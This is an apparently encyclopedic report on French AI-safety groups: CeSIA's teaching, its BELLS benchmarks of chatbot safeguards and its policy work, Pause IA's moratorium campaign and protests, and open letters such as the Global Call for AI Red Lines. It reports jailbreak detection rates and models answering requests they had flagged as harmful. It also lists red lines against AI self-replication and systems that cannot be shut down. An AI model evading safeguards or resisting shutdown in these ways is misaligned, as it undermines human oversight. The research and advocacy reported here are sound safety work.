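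The courses are accredited and count towards a degree. This is among the firmest evidence that CeSIA has gained scientific standing in France, since a school has to agree to award the credit. But agreeing does not commit the school to any view about extinction. A department can think that students should learn to test a model for dangerous behaviour and still consider superintelligence a myth.

CeSIA and Ségerie have become more confident over time in claiming that his course was the first of its kind. Ségerie told Techniques de l'Ingénieur in November 2024 that it was the first course on the safety of general-purpose AI in France and perhaps in the European Union. About a month later, CeSIA put a question mark after the European part of the claim. Ségerie now states without qualification on his curriculum vitae that it was the first accredited course of its kind in the Union.

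The teaching material grew into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, which Ségerie wrote with Markov Grey and others. Most of the money came from a "regrant" on Manifund by Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS research training programme, who chose to support the book from a budget that other donors had supplied. Ségerie says more than 1,000 students worldwide use it, but he doesn't say how he counted them. Because the book is in English, it has probably done more for CeSIA's reputation abroad than at home. CeSIA put recordings of the course on YouTube for French speakers.

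### BELLS: testing the systems that watch over language models

CeSIA's main research project, BELLS (Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards), tests the supervision systems used with chatbots, whereas most safety tests examine the model itself. Supervision systems are separate programs that check what the user asks and what the model answers. Companies that offer chatbots to the public add them because they rarely rely on the model alone to refuse dangerous requests. Some of these systems look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse.

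*BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed testing safeguards on both well-known failures and kinds they had not encountered before. The second test matters because a filter that recognises only old attacks will do well in a demonstration but badly against an inventive attacker. In CeSIA's first results, every safeguard detected fewer than 34.2 per cent of the jailbreaks in at least one set of examples.

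The next version, presented in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), compared specialised misuse-detection products with general-purpose models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. Surprisingly, the general models did much better. In certain tests, some specialised products detected almost none of the harmful questions, even direct ones. The paper concluded that a system needs broad abilities to recognise the many forms misuse can take.

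They also found that the general models often answered questions they had themselves correctly labelled harmful. Claude 3.7, an American model, did so in up to 30 per cent of cases, and Mistral Large in more than half. The Mistral Large figure is the most relevant to the French debate because it measures a weakness in the country's leading AI product and does not depend on speculation about superintelligence.

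In June 2026, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) partly revised the headline finding. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured speed, cost and false alarms as well as detection. False alarms matter because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are harmful. A filter that detects 95 per cent of them catches 950, but if it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it also blocks nearly 10,000 harmless ones.

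On ordinary harmful content, the best specialised systems now matched the best general models, with detection rates of 93 to 96 per cent, and specialised systems were typically about five times as fast. General models still had the higher median detection rate on three of the four sets of jailbreaks, but they were slower, and the leading commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times as much. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that no one would have expected these results from the 2025 paper. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one used newer products and left borderline requests out of its content tests.

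The revision counts in CeSIA's favour, because Hadrien Mariaccia, who works there and led the 2025 study, published results that make existing safeguards look considerably better. CeSIA has said openly that it values research partly because it supplies "new narratives" for discussions of AI risk, so a reader might reasonably suspect it of publishing only what suits its message.

BELLS covers only some of the risks that concern CeSIA. *BELLS-O* includes requests connected with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, among other harms, but excludes loss of control as inapplicable to supervision systems of this kind. CeSIA's best-developed research is therefore about people misusing AI, and has little bearing on the dispute with Yann LeCun over whether an AI system could act against people by itself.

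### The European Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most powerful general-purpose models. Ségerie explained to Techniques de l'Ingénieur that the law, as adopted in 2024, called for extensive tests without defining them. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The four systemic risks it names are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Including loss of control gave official recognition to a concern that many French commentators had called science fiction.

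Ségerie says that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and that the final draft includes some of its recommendations "verbatim". The recruitment notice also says that CeSIA's contributions went into the Code. Neither document identifies the recommendations or the passages. An outsider would need to compare CeSIA's submissions with the successive drafts, and even identical wording would not prove CeSIA's influence if other contributors had asked for the same thing. CeSIA's account of taking part is specific and plausible, but only its own word supports the claim that it changed the text.

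Ségerie also lists a more clearly defined role, as an evaluator from 2026 to 2028 for the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. He works in a consortium with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp on harmful manipulation. His part is risk modelling, which involves setting out the steps by which a model could lead to harm and estimating how likely each one is. An appointment to do technical work is stronger evidence of an organisation's standing than an invitation to comment on a draft, because the regulator is relying on the organisation's competence.

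CeSIA is dissatisfied with the rules it helped to discuss. Its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, complains that AI companies assess their own models against thresholds of acceptable risk they set themselves, whereas a pressure cooker cannot go on sale in Europe without a certificate from a third party. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* makes a similar objection to the Commission's proposals to simplify the Act, saying they would make AI suppliers judges in their own case.

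The July newsletter also contains an aviation comparison, a better one than the placard about a 14 per cent risk of an accident. European rules for large aircraft require that any failure capable of destroying the plane have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, or less than once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. The regulator's own pilots take part in the test flights. CeSIA is comparing two sets of rules, so it does not need to know the probability of an AI catastrophe. The comparison is limited because aviation engineers can calculate failure rates from long experience with parts and materials, and nobody can yet do the same for a language model. Europe could adopt independent inspection for AI long before a numerical standard.

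On 9 July 2026, two years after Ségerie's team began helping to fill in the details of the law, CeSIA and six other European organisations wrote to the Commission's president, asking her to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to do so on 2 August, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue.

SaferAI, another organisation with French founders, has similar aims to CeSIA but a narrower focus on risk management. It rates how well AI companies control the dangers of their models, and works on the technical standards that will support the AI Act. Its audience is companies, regulators and standards bodies, and the companies can dispute a rating point by point. CeSIA's teaching reaches people long before they hold jobs in such organisations, but its effects are slower and harder to trace. Siméon Campos, who leads SaferAI, also co-founded EffiSciences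 and advises CeSIA, so the two groups share a history. ML4Good also names SaferAI among the employers of its former participants. Given these links, the same advice from both groups should not count as two independent opinions.

### Expert roles at the OECD

A small group can reach many governments at once through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries. Variengien and his colleague Charles Martinet wrote *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), about the new national testing bodies, for the OECD's AI blog. Ségerie and Stuart Russell, a leading British computer scientist, later wrote a post there about red lines. CeSIA also says it exchanged information with the OECD on how to set numerical risk thresholds.

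Some of the titles sound more important than the roles. Ségerie calls himself an "OECD AI Expert", but the OECD lists him as an observer representing civil society in its expert network and as a contributor to its blog. Its page on Variengien describes him only as a contributor. The OECD notes on both pages that the authors' opinions are their own.

BELLS appears in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and both CeSIA and Ségerie mention this among their achievements. But the catalogue entry, *BELLS*, warns that the OECD neither vets nor endorses the tools it lists, and the entry's section for examples of use is empty.

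CeSIA had a more substantial task in SAFE, a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. SAFE aimed to map the risks of AI and match each with possible solutions. The OECD's *GPAI SAFE project report* presents the project in two parts, one of which is called "Mapping AGI Safety Solutions". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system as capable as a person across most mental tasks. The project was working on how to make such a system safe, although many French sceptics thought the idea of AGI too speculative for public policy.

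### Whose money, and whose evidence

CeSIA's funding leaves it open to the criticism that Pajot directed at effective altruism. Donors abroad who already fear an AI catastrophe pay a French organisation to explain that fear to French officials. CeSIA partly answers this by publishing the names of its main donors, and says that some grants are unrestricted while others pay for particular projects. Selection by donors remains a problem, since an organisation whose researchers concluded that the risk was negligible would probably lose most of its donors.

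French industry might be no better as a source of money, because CeSIA tests products that companies sell and could face a conflict of interest. Waibl and colleagues point out that the publisher of a rival ranking of safeguards also sells safeguards, and that its own products lead most categories. Philanthropic money has spared CeSIA that conflict. Public research grants would avoid both problems, but CeSIA reports none among its main sources, apart from Erasmus+ support for the camps.

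A more serious weakness is that nearly all the counts of students, careers and adopted recommendations come from CeSIA or its director, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the organisation. In its recruitment notice, CeSIA raises a similar concern about AI companies, comparing them to the banks that, before the 2008 crash, used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. CeSIA recognised part of its own problem in its account of its first year, where it promised articles on how it would measure its projects and estimate what would have happened without them. Estimating that is harder, because some of the people who attended a camp would have entered the field anyway.

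CeSIA said it was advising the French government on the national body for AI evaluation and had close links with LNE, the national testing laboratory. This access did not bring a formal role when the body, INESIA, opened on 31 January 2025. LNE (2025) reports that INESIA had four members: LNE itself, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government office that analyses digital platforms. All four are public bodies, so CeSIA's absence does not suggest that it was rejected, but the membership also gives no evidence that its advice had an effect.

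French AI companies have shown less interest in CeSIA's work than French universities have. Mistral AI came to one of its round tables, and Milo Rignell of LightOn, a French developer of language models, sits on its board. These contacts are useful, but neither means that the company has adopted CeSIA's work. In March 2026 CeSIA helped to organise a workshop in London on comparing developers' risk thresholds, and the two laboratories that Ségerie names as participants are Anthropic and Google DeepMind. His list of achievements mentions no French company that has used BELLS to choose or improve a safeguard, even though the 2025 study identified a specific fault for Mistral to correct.

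## Pause IA: the demand for a moratorium and the street protests

Pause IA believes that persuading experts and officials, as CeSIA tries to do, is not enough, because a politician who accepts the argument still gains nothing by acting on it. The international movement encountered this problem in February 2026, when it held a conference at the European Parliament. Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the movement's position but asked for more public support. In France, Pause IA tries to build that support through members, local groups, letters to politicians and marches, with a pause as its single demand.

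### An engineer's project that became an association

Maxime Fournes worked for about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and at one time in quantitative finance. After GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came out in 2022, he took a sabbatical to decide what to do about the danger of AI. He joined PauseAI in November 2023, according to its *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Joep Meindertsma had started the movement earlier that year on a Discord chat server. Fournes then volunteered full-time for two years, mostly on the French branch, which he launched with Gilles Bréda.

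At the end of 2025 he became head of the international organisation, and Clémence Peyrot succeeded him in France. He was an engineer, whereas she had been a campaign manager at PAZ, an animal advocacy group. Her experience fits the post described in *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)*. PauseAI asked for proven leadership in community organising and said that success would depend largely on how many active members the director helped to recruit. It offered a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000.

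Pause IA is an association with its own board, but its director also reports to the international organisation. National chapters make most of their own decisions. They may add to a small set of common documents but not contradict them. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that the international organisation can revoke, and important press requests go to its communications director. The leaders designed these rules to stop a fast-growing movement from drifting into violence or a general hostility to technology.

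By mid-2026 the French branch had more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll, and had launched ten local groups since December. Da Rui and Fournes call it the movement's first self-sustaining chapter. Subscriptions alone could hardly sustain it, since a hundred members would each have to pay €450 a year to cover the lowest advertised salary, before social charges. Da Rui and Fournes do not name the branch's other sources of income. In June 2026 ChannelNews still called Pause IA an association of volunteers when it reported that the group had welcomed the G7's new interest in AI risk.

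PauseAI's international network had spent less than $600,000 across more than fifteen countries since 2023. CeSIA had budgeted more than half that sum for its first twelve months. PauseAI's leaders expected to run out of money in October 2026 and asked for at least $300,000 a year to survive.

Fournes told La Tribune that his movement had no direct links with effective altruism or longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. This claim is easier to defend for France than for the federation, because PauseAI's German chapter finds some of its local leaders through effective altruism groups, and the 2026 appeal for funds addressed the AI safety community in its own language of expected value.

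### What would stop, and until when

PauseAI publishes its demand in dated versions. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wanted to halt the training of general-purpose models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. A model would fall under the ban if it met any one of three criteria:

- it has more than a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations;
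- its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities.

The AI Act also uses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The Act requires tests and reports for such models, whereas PauseAI would forbid training them. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with a score of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about the same, so the threshold hardly changed, but the rule became easier to apply. It also became easier to meet by accident, because developers have learned to reach such scores with much smaller models. A rule written for the most advanced models of 2023 would now cover many ordinary products.

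The treaty would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval to release a model, and to begin any training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins. Models that small can run on a phone, so with this threshold the agency would spend much of its time reviewing harmless projects.

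In 2024 PauseAI expected all UN members to sign a moratorium treaty after a summit. By February 2025 it had concluded that the summits produced nothing binding and that ordinary treaties take years. It asked for a new procedure that would be fast, include the United States and China, and give no single country a veto. The proposal does not explain how a treaty could bind a great power that refused it.

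Training would resume when "we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". A company that solved alignment would still need political consent, because PauseAI considers a superintelligence too powerful for one firm or one country to control. PauseAI (2026) specifies that a sufficiently large coalition of countries could veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, or object to the instructions and values its makers had given it.

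Pause IA's statement for its first protest, in May 2024, called for a worldwide referendum on building superhuman AI, but its proposals of October 2024 and February 2025 do not include one. Some of its other demands would slow the industry without a treaty, such as banning training on copyrighted material and making developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems.

### Why hardware matters

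*La faisabilité d'une pause*, Pause IA's fullest defence in French of its demand for a moratorium, relies on the fact that a government can find a building full of specialised chips but cannot easily see which algorithm a company is running. It compares the chips to the materials that inspectors track to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and names three bottlenecks in the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC in Taiwan is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in California designs the best ones for AI.

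A rough calculation shows why a forbidden training run would be hard to hide. If one advanced chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days. Ten thousand chips would finish in 29 days, but a hundred chips would need almost eight years. Anyone breaking the ban would therefore have to buy thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, put them in one place or connect them, and power them for weeks.

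PauseAI wants inspectors to track chips from the factory onwards, monitor electricity use, inspect data centres and chip plants, trace funding and reward whistleblowers. The supply chain also gives a small country like the Netherlands some power. PauseAI notes that the Dutch company ASML has already blocked some exports on national security grounds and can shut its machines down remotely. PauseAI called a protest in Amsterdam for 13 December 2025 to demand that ASML sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium, with oversight by an independent Dutch regulator.

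The nuclear comparison makes the plan look easier to enforce than it would be. Enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while the same AI chips train models, run chatbots and serve research, so an inspector who finds them must still establish what they are being used for. Controls on new machines would not cover chips that companies have already installed. A state that signs the treaty could also move its research to one that has not, and the signatories would have to pay to monitor every country outside the treaty.

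Progress in efficiency is a more serious problem, as PauseAI admits. If better chips and methods halved the number of chips needed each year, after ten years about ten chips could do the work of ten thousand. PauseAI expects that people might one day train a dangerous model on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms and even improvements in computing hardware. It compared the first of these limits to the ban on illegal pornography in 2024, and to restrictions on dangerous biological research in 2026. The pause would then grow from inspecting a few hundred buildings to restricting what scientists may publish, which researchers in France would probably resist more than the original ban.

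Pause IA also argues from precedent. Its best case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which 197 parties banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Emissions of such substances have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1986. Salim Boujaddi, the student with the aeroplane placard, had the same treaty in mind. But industry could replace the gases with other products, and a company that wants a more capable model has no substitute for it. The Biological Weapons Convention, another of Pause IA's examples, is less encouraging. It has 185 members but no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. The essay's most interesting example is human cloning, which some 60 countries banned after a non-binding United Nations declaration. Pause IA knows of no proven case since. It concludes that a series of national laws might serve in place of a treaty, but few companies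 ever had a large commercial interest in cloning people.

### Would rivals overtake whoever stopped?

PauseAI accepts the premise of this objection, that a country or company is unlikely to give up its advantage while others continue, and gives it as the reason for wanting a treaty. At a protest in San Francisco in November 2026, the former software engineer Zack M. Davis said that if Anthropic or the United States stopped alone, OpenAI or China would gain a dangerous lead, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. franceinfo's *Anthropic, l'un des fleurons de l'intelligence artificielle, suggère à ses rivaux* (2026) reports that Anthropic, itself a leading developer, proposed a worldwide system through which developers could agree to slow down or stop without fearing that a rival would get ahead.

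Pause IA has not always been consistent about this. Its French essay says that a pause in the United States, or only in California, might be enough because China and the rest of the world seemed far behind. That made the plan look simpler, but it depended on the American lead lasting, which nobody could guarantee. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking Washington to act against Chinese laboratories suspected of reproducing the abilities of American models by studying their answers. If they can do that, the American lead would not last long after a pause began.

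The main question is therefore whether China and the United States would sign. Da Rui and Fournes point out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about existential risk and that China's 2025 AI safety framework lists loss of control. They also mention reports of a $295 billion Chinese plan for data centres. KultureGeek's *La Chine accuse Anthropic de transformer le ralentissement de l'IA en arme* reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, accused him of using safety to hold China back. Donald Trump also dismissed the idea. The newspaper does not speak for the Chinese government, and Amodei had also asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China. A treaty that bound both countries equally might be better received.

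The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* doubts that the world still has the political capacity to stop the AI race. Da Rui and Fournes reply that this belief is partly self-fulfilling, since people who think nobody can stop the race do not try. They are right that the belief discourages action, but it could still be true.

PauseAI is also weakest where it most needs support. It has no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. Pause IA can press only the French government, which cannot halt American or Chinese training runs. At most, France could bring other countries together, as Britain did at Bletchley Park in 2023. Pause IA asked it to use its 2026 G7 presidency to do something similar.

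### Would France lose most?

A ban on training models above the level of GPT-4 would affect companies unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic already own models well beyond that level and could go on selling them if the agency approved, while a French company trying to catch up could not train its next model. Mistral AI suspected the American laboratories of wanting roughly this result from much milder rules. Officials who saw falling behind as the real danger would see the moratorium as a decision to stay behind permanently.

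PauseAI has no specifically French answer, but one could be built from its proposal. Narrow systems would remain legal, so French companies could still sell tools for medicine or industry. A pause would also stop the American lead from growing, which no French investment plan has done. The proposed veto for a coalition of countries would give France some say over superhuman AI, whereas in an unrestricted race it would probably have to accept whatever the winner built. These points are most persuasive to someone who expects France to lose the race. An official who thinks Mistral can win, or who doubts that superhuman AI is coming, has little reason to accept the proposal.

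### Who would decide that the pause was over?

PauseAI's proposed pause could be permanent, so people who support it as a temporary measure might in effect be supporting a ban. A medicines regulator can end a delay because it knows which trials a drug must pass, but nobody has written an equivalent test for a superintelligence. PauseAI itself says that tests of a finished model are not enough on their own. It also accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case it would never allow anyone to train such systems.

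The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, would reverse the burden of proof. Its *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a conditional treaty under which development continues until AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable, at which point a pause would begin. This gives officials something specific to decide, and governments could sign it without agreeing that the danger is already here. But the treaty works only if the institutes recognise the danger in time, and OpenAI's delay in understanding the break-in at Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt that they would.

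Da Rui and Fournes are more flexible about the pause than their placards suggest. They call it an instrument and say they would support a better way to prevent catastrophe if one appeared, but that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". They probably have a point, but this leaves Pause IA publicly defending a demand whose hardest details, what the threshold would be and how the pause would end, remain unsettled.

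### The protests in numbers

| Date | Place | Occasion | Attendance | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Paris | Before the Seoul summit | Fewer than 10 | La Tribune's reporter |
| February 2025 | Several countries | The Paris summit | No figure | |
| By June 2026 | Three French cities | Campaign on AI and jobs | No figure | |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | Before a meeting of Trump and Xi | About 100 | Clémence Peyrot, Pause IA |

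The first protest took place outside a metro station in the seventh arrondissement, with almost as many journalists as demonstrators. Protesters met the same day in nine other cities, from Sydney to San Francisco. La Tribune lists protests in nine countries, including France, while PauseAI counts thirteen. In Paris, some protesters asked for controls on what AI can do, others for more spending on AI ethics to balance the money going into data centres, and others simply for a pause. Three first-year students from Télécom Paris, an engineering school, had brought placards but not yet decided what to write on them. They complained that their teachers hardly mentioned the risks.

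In February 2025 PauseAI held a larger international protest, timed to coincide with the Paris summit, with new groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Pause IA also prepared a conference before the summit and hoped to attract more than 200 people. According to PauseAI, its French protests had led to about thirty press articles by the end of that year.

Under Peyrot the branch did more between demonstrations. It asked candidates in the 2026 municipal elections to sign pledges on AI safety, and built a G7 summit campaign that other countries' chapters could copy. Its part in an international campaign on employment included a public survey, more than seventy testimonies, six partner organisations and the simultaneous protests in three cities. Supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to politicians through Activoice, a tool that lets a person write to a representative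 in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes say the number of these messages matters more than their prose, but an official may still discount a message sent so quickly.

The employment campaign used people's fear of losing their jobs to start conversations about catastrophe. It may attract people who would be put off by talk of extinction, but these recruits may not care much about the movement's main purpose. A volunteer director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's article, estimated that about half of those who join there are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI.

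Autumn 2026 should have been Pause IA's best opportunity so far. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Fournes published a post, *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, urging supporters to spend the next few days contacting journalists and policymakers and organising protests. His theory of change is that a shocking event briefly makes people willing to act, and that an organisation already in place can then turn their alarm into political pressure.

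The Paris march came two months later. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) announced a route from the American embassy to the Chinese one, chosen because Pause IA most wants those two governments to sign. Linternaute's *Manifestations du 14 novembre* (2026) listed the route as Place de la Concorde, beside the American embassy, to the Trocadéro, from 11 a.m. to 1 p.m. The authorities expected 30,000 to 60,000 demonstrators in Paris that day, most of them protesting against the cost of living, police violence and violence against children. If those forecasts were right, Pause IA's marchers made up between one in 300 and one in 600 of the demonstrators.

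Turnout had grown at least tenfold since 2024, although a journalist made the first count and an organiser the last. About a hundred people marched, roughly the number of paying members in the branch, so the march may have drawn few non-members. Some sympathisers may have stayed at home because the interior minister had warned of unauthorised marches and clashes with the police. The turnout was reasonable by the movement's standards. About 150 people came in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and PauseAI's record is the 300 who marched in London in February 2026, at a protest it organised jointly with groups concerned about present-day harms.

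Da Rui and Fournes say they hold protests to show how many people care and how serious they are. By that measure, the November march would have shown politicians that this public was still very small. But the marchers were more united than those of 2024, since they now had one demand. Peyrot explained the demand by saying that only a treaty between states could stop the race, because people could not rely on companies to keep them safe.

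### Michaël Trazzi and Stop The AI Race

Pause IA acted that day alongside Stop The AI Race, a movement founded by the Frenchman Michaël Trazzi, which organised simultaneous gatherings in about twenty cities, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, a report from the news agency AFP. It was the movement's fourth demonstration since March. Trazzi spoke through a megaphone outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and said he wanted his niece Sophia to have a future.

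Linternaute listed both groups as organisers in Paris, but Peyrot supplied the count and spoke to AFP. Pause IA contributed the local members and contacts, and Stop The AI Race a common date and an international story. AFP's report reached readers as far away as Argentina, which a march of a hundred people in Paris would not have achieved alone.

The two groups' demands overlap but differ. Stop The AI Race asked Trump and Xi Jinping, who planned to meet the following week at a summit in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. PauseAI's ban would start much lower, at models that already exist, and would eventually need every country to take part. A ban on superintelligence alone is easier to explain and threatens fewer companies. But inspectors can measure computing power before training starts, while they would have to judge whether a future system will surpass people at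 nearly everything. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a text from the American institute MIRI linked to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has to define superintelligence by what a system could plan and do, which is hard to establish without building the system.

### Pause IA beside CeSIA

Under CeSIA's red lines, a developer could keep training models as long as they lacked the forbidden abilities, whereas PauseAI's plan would require the developer to demonstrate safety before training starts. Governments could adopt red lines one at a time, and Europe could enforce some of them without waiting for the United States and China.

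Pause IA differs from CeSIA in tone as much as in remedy. Fournes has described the laboratories as "people who are trying to build a God-like entity" that will most likely kill everyone. A company can repeat CeSIA's tests of misuse filters and dispute the results, whereas it can do little with Fournes's statement except agree or disagree. But CeSIA's detection rates are unlikely to draw people to a street protest, and it has no members who might write to their deputies.

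Da Rui and Fournes see these as complementary roles. They borrow a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American activist who thought that successful movements need citizens, reformers, organisers and rebels. CeSIA would be a reformer, since it works with institutions. PauseAI claims the organiser's role and rejects the rebel's, because it keeps its protests peaceful and wants mainstream politicians to feel safe associating with it. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that Moyer's scheme is a practitioner's rule of thumb.

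In its French essay, Pause IA makes the bolder claim that campaigning for a pause makes other technical and political proposals look reasonable and so more likely to win support. An official who has just heard a demand to stop all advanced training may find independent tests a modest request, but may also decide that everyone who talks about catastrophe is an extremist and stop dealing with CeSIA. Pause IA cites no study on either possibility.

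The most favourable evidence for Pause IA's theory comes from the conference in Brussels. Da Rui and Fournes credit it with leading Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, to suggest that the Code of Practice move towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. This fits the theory, since a radical group hosted the event and the proposal was moderate. But Benifei knew the subject well before PauseAI invited him, and the keynote speaker was the scientist Stuart Russell, who has also worked with CeSIA's director.

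There is also some evidence of harm, though it comes from the United States. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's fundraising appeal, a man who works with other AI safety advocates complained that the leader of PauseAI US had repeatedly made personal attacks on him and his colleagues, which made cooperation difficult. An employee of PauseAI US defended her for confronting people who take jobs at AI companies. The commenter also blamed PauseAI for continuing to share a name with PauseAI US, and another participant doubted that the public would distinguish between the two. Pause IA shares the name too, so it could suffer for conduct it does not control.

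Neither episode shows how French officials react. A researcher could find out by taking two similar groups of officials, describing the moratorium Pause IA demands to only one group, and then asking both how reasonable they consider CeSIA's red lines.

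## Open letters and their French signatories

Signing an open letter takes much less time than marching with Pause IA, so letters can bring together people who would never campaign. But readers seldom learn which part of a letter persuaded a particular signatory. This matters for the campaign CeSIA started in 2025, because its French supporters include a professor who regards talk of superintelligence as marketing.

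### The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked developers to make their systems more accurate and easier to interpret, and to help governments regulate faster and fund safety research. It gave its reasons as questions, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda, whether they should automate even fulfilling jobs or develop non-human minds that might replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation.

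Alliance VITA, a French association best known for opposing abortion and euthanasia, replied three weeks later. Its *Call for a Pause in Artificial Intelligence Developments* (2023) dismissed the questions about replacement and control as science fiction. The association was more worried about the personal data that ChatGPT collected and the suicide of a Belgian father after a chatbot encouraged his despair. It also thought a moratorium would be impossible to carry out, because developers worldwide set their own pace and no international law could restrain them.

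Alliance VITA also noted that Elon Musk's foundation had supplied about €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million in 2021, and that Musk had just announced large investments in AI for Twitter while supporting the pause. This is a reason to question his motives, but it has no bearing on whether a pause was wise. The objection about enforcement was stronger, and no major laboratory announced a pause.

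The letter had 1,000 signatures at its launch and 20,000 by 11 April, but according to Alliance VITA, nobody had checked the signatories' roles or professions. A French name on the list is therefore weak evidence that the person signed. Yann LeCun's refusal to sign is better documented. Alliance VITA cited him and Chloé Clavel, a researcher at the engineering school Télécom Paris, for the view that ChatGPT was not a technological revolution and that what was new was the public's access to it.

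Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no measures, so there was nothing to enforce, and Sam Altman could sign it and continue building more powerful models. LeCun did not sign, which was conspicuous because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did, and the three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

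### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, CeSIA and its partners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments for specific prohibitions rather than asking laboratories for a general halt. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie told reporters that if nations could not yet agree on what they wanted to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do", according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* (2025).

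CeSIA organised the call with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Another 20 organisations joined as partners. Bengio, Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao had already called for red lines with other scientists at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). All three also signed the new call.

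The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement within 15 months, by the end of 2026, with the red lines already in operation and "robust enforcement mechanisms". On their website, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines set a more modest goal for the same date. Either someone would have initiated a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would have started talks on a treaty. This goal is more realistic. Even the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which the organisers cite as a precedent and which was negotiated unusually quickly, took 14 months from the first conference to signature and another 15 to enter into force.

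The website gives ten examples of possible prohibitions. The first six concern how people use AI, and the last four concern what AI systems can do.

| Possible prohibition | Precedent that the organisers attach to it |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Agreement between the United States and China |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | None |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | UNESCO recommendation adopted by 193 states |
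| Systems that pass for human without disclosing that they are AI | None |
| Generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating minors | None |
| Mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts | None |
| Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | None |
| Systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions |
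| Self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation | Consensus among senior Chinese and American scientists |
| Systems that people cannot shut down at once after losing control | Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 |

The European Union has legislated on several of these. The AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. Chatbots have had to identify themselves since 2 August 2026, and a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material applies from 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The organisers say that they do not endorse any particular red line and that scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together.

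Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call at the UN's 80th-anniversary meeting. The organisers presented it again at UN headquarters three days later. Bengio also drew attention to it at the Security Council, according to Ségerie.

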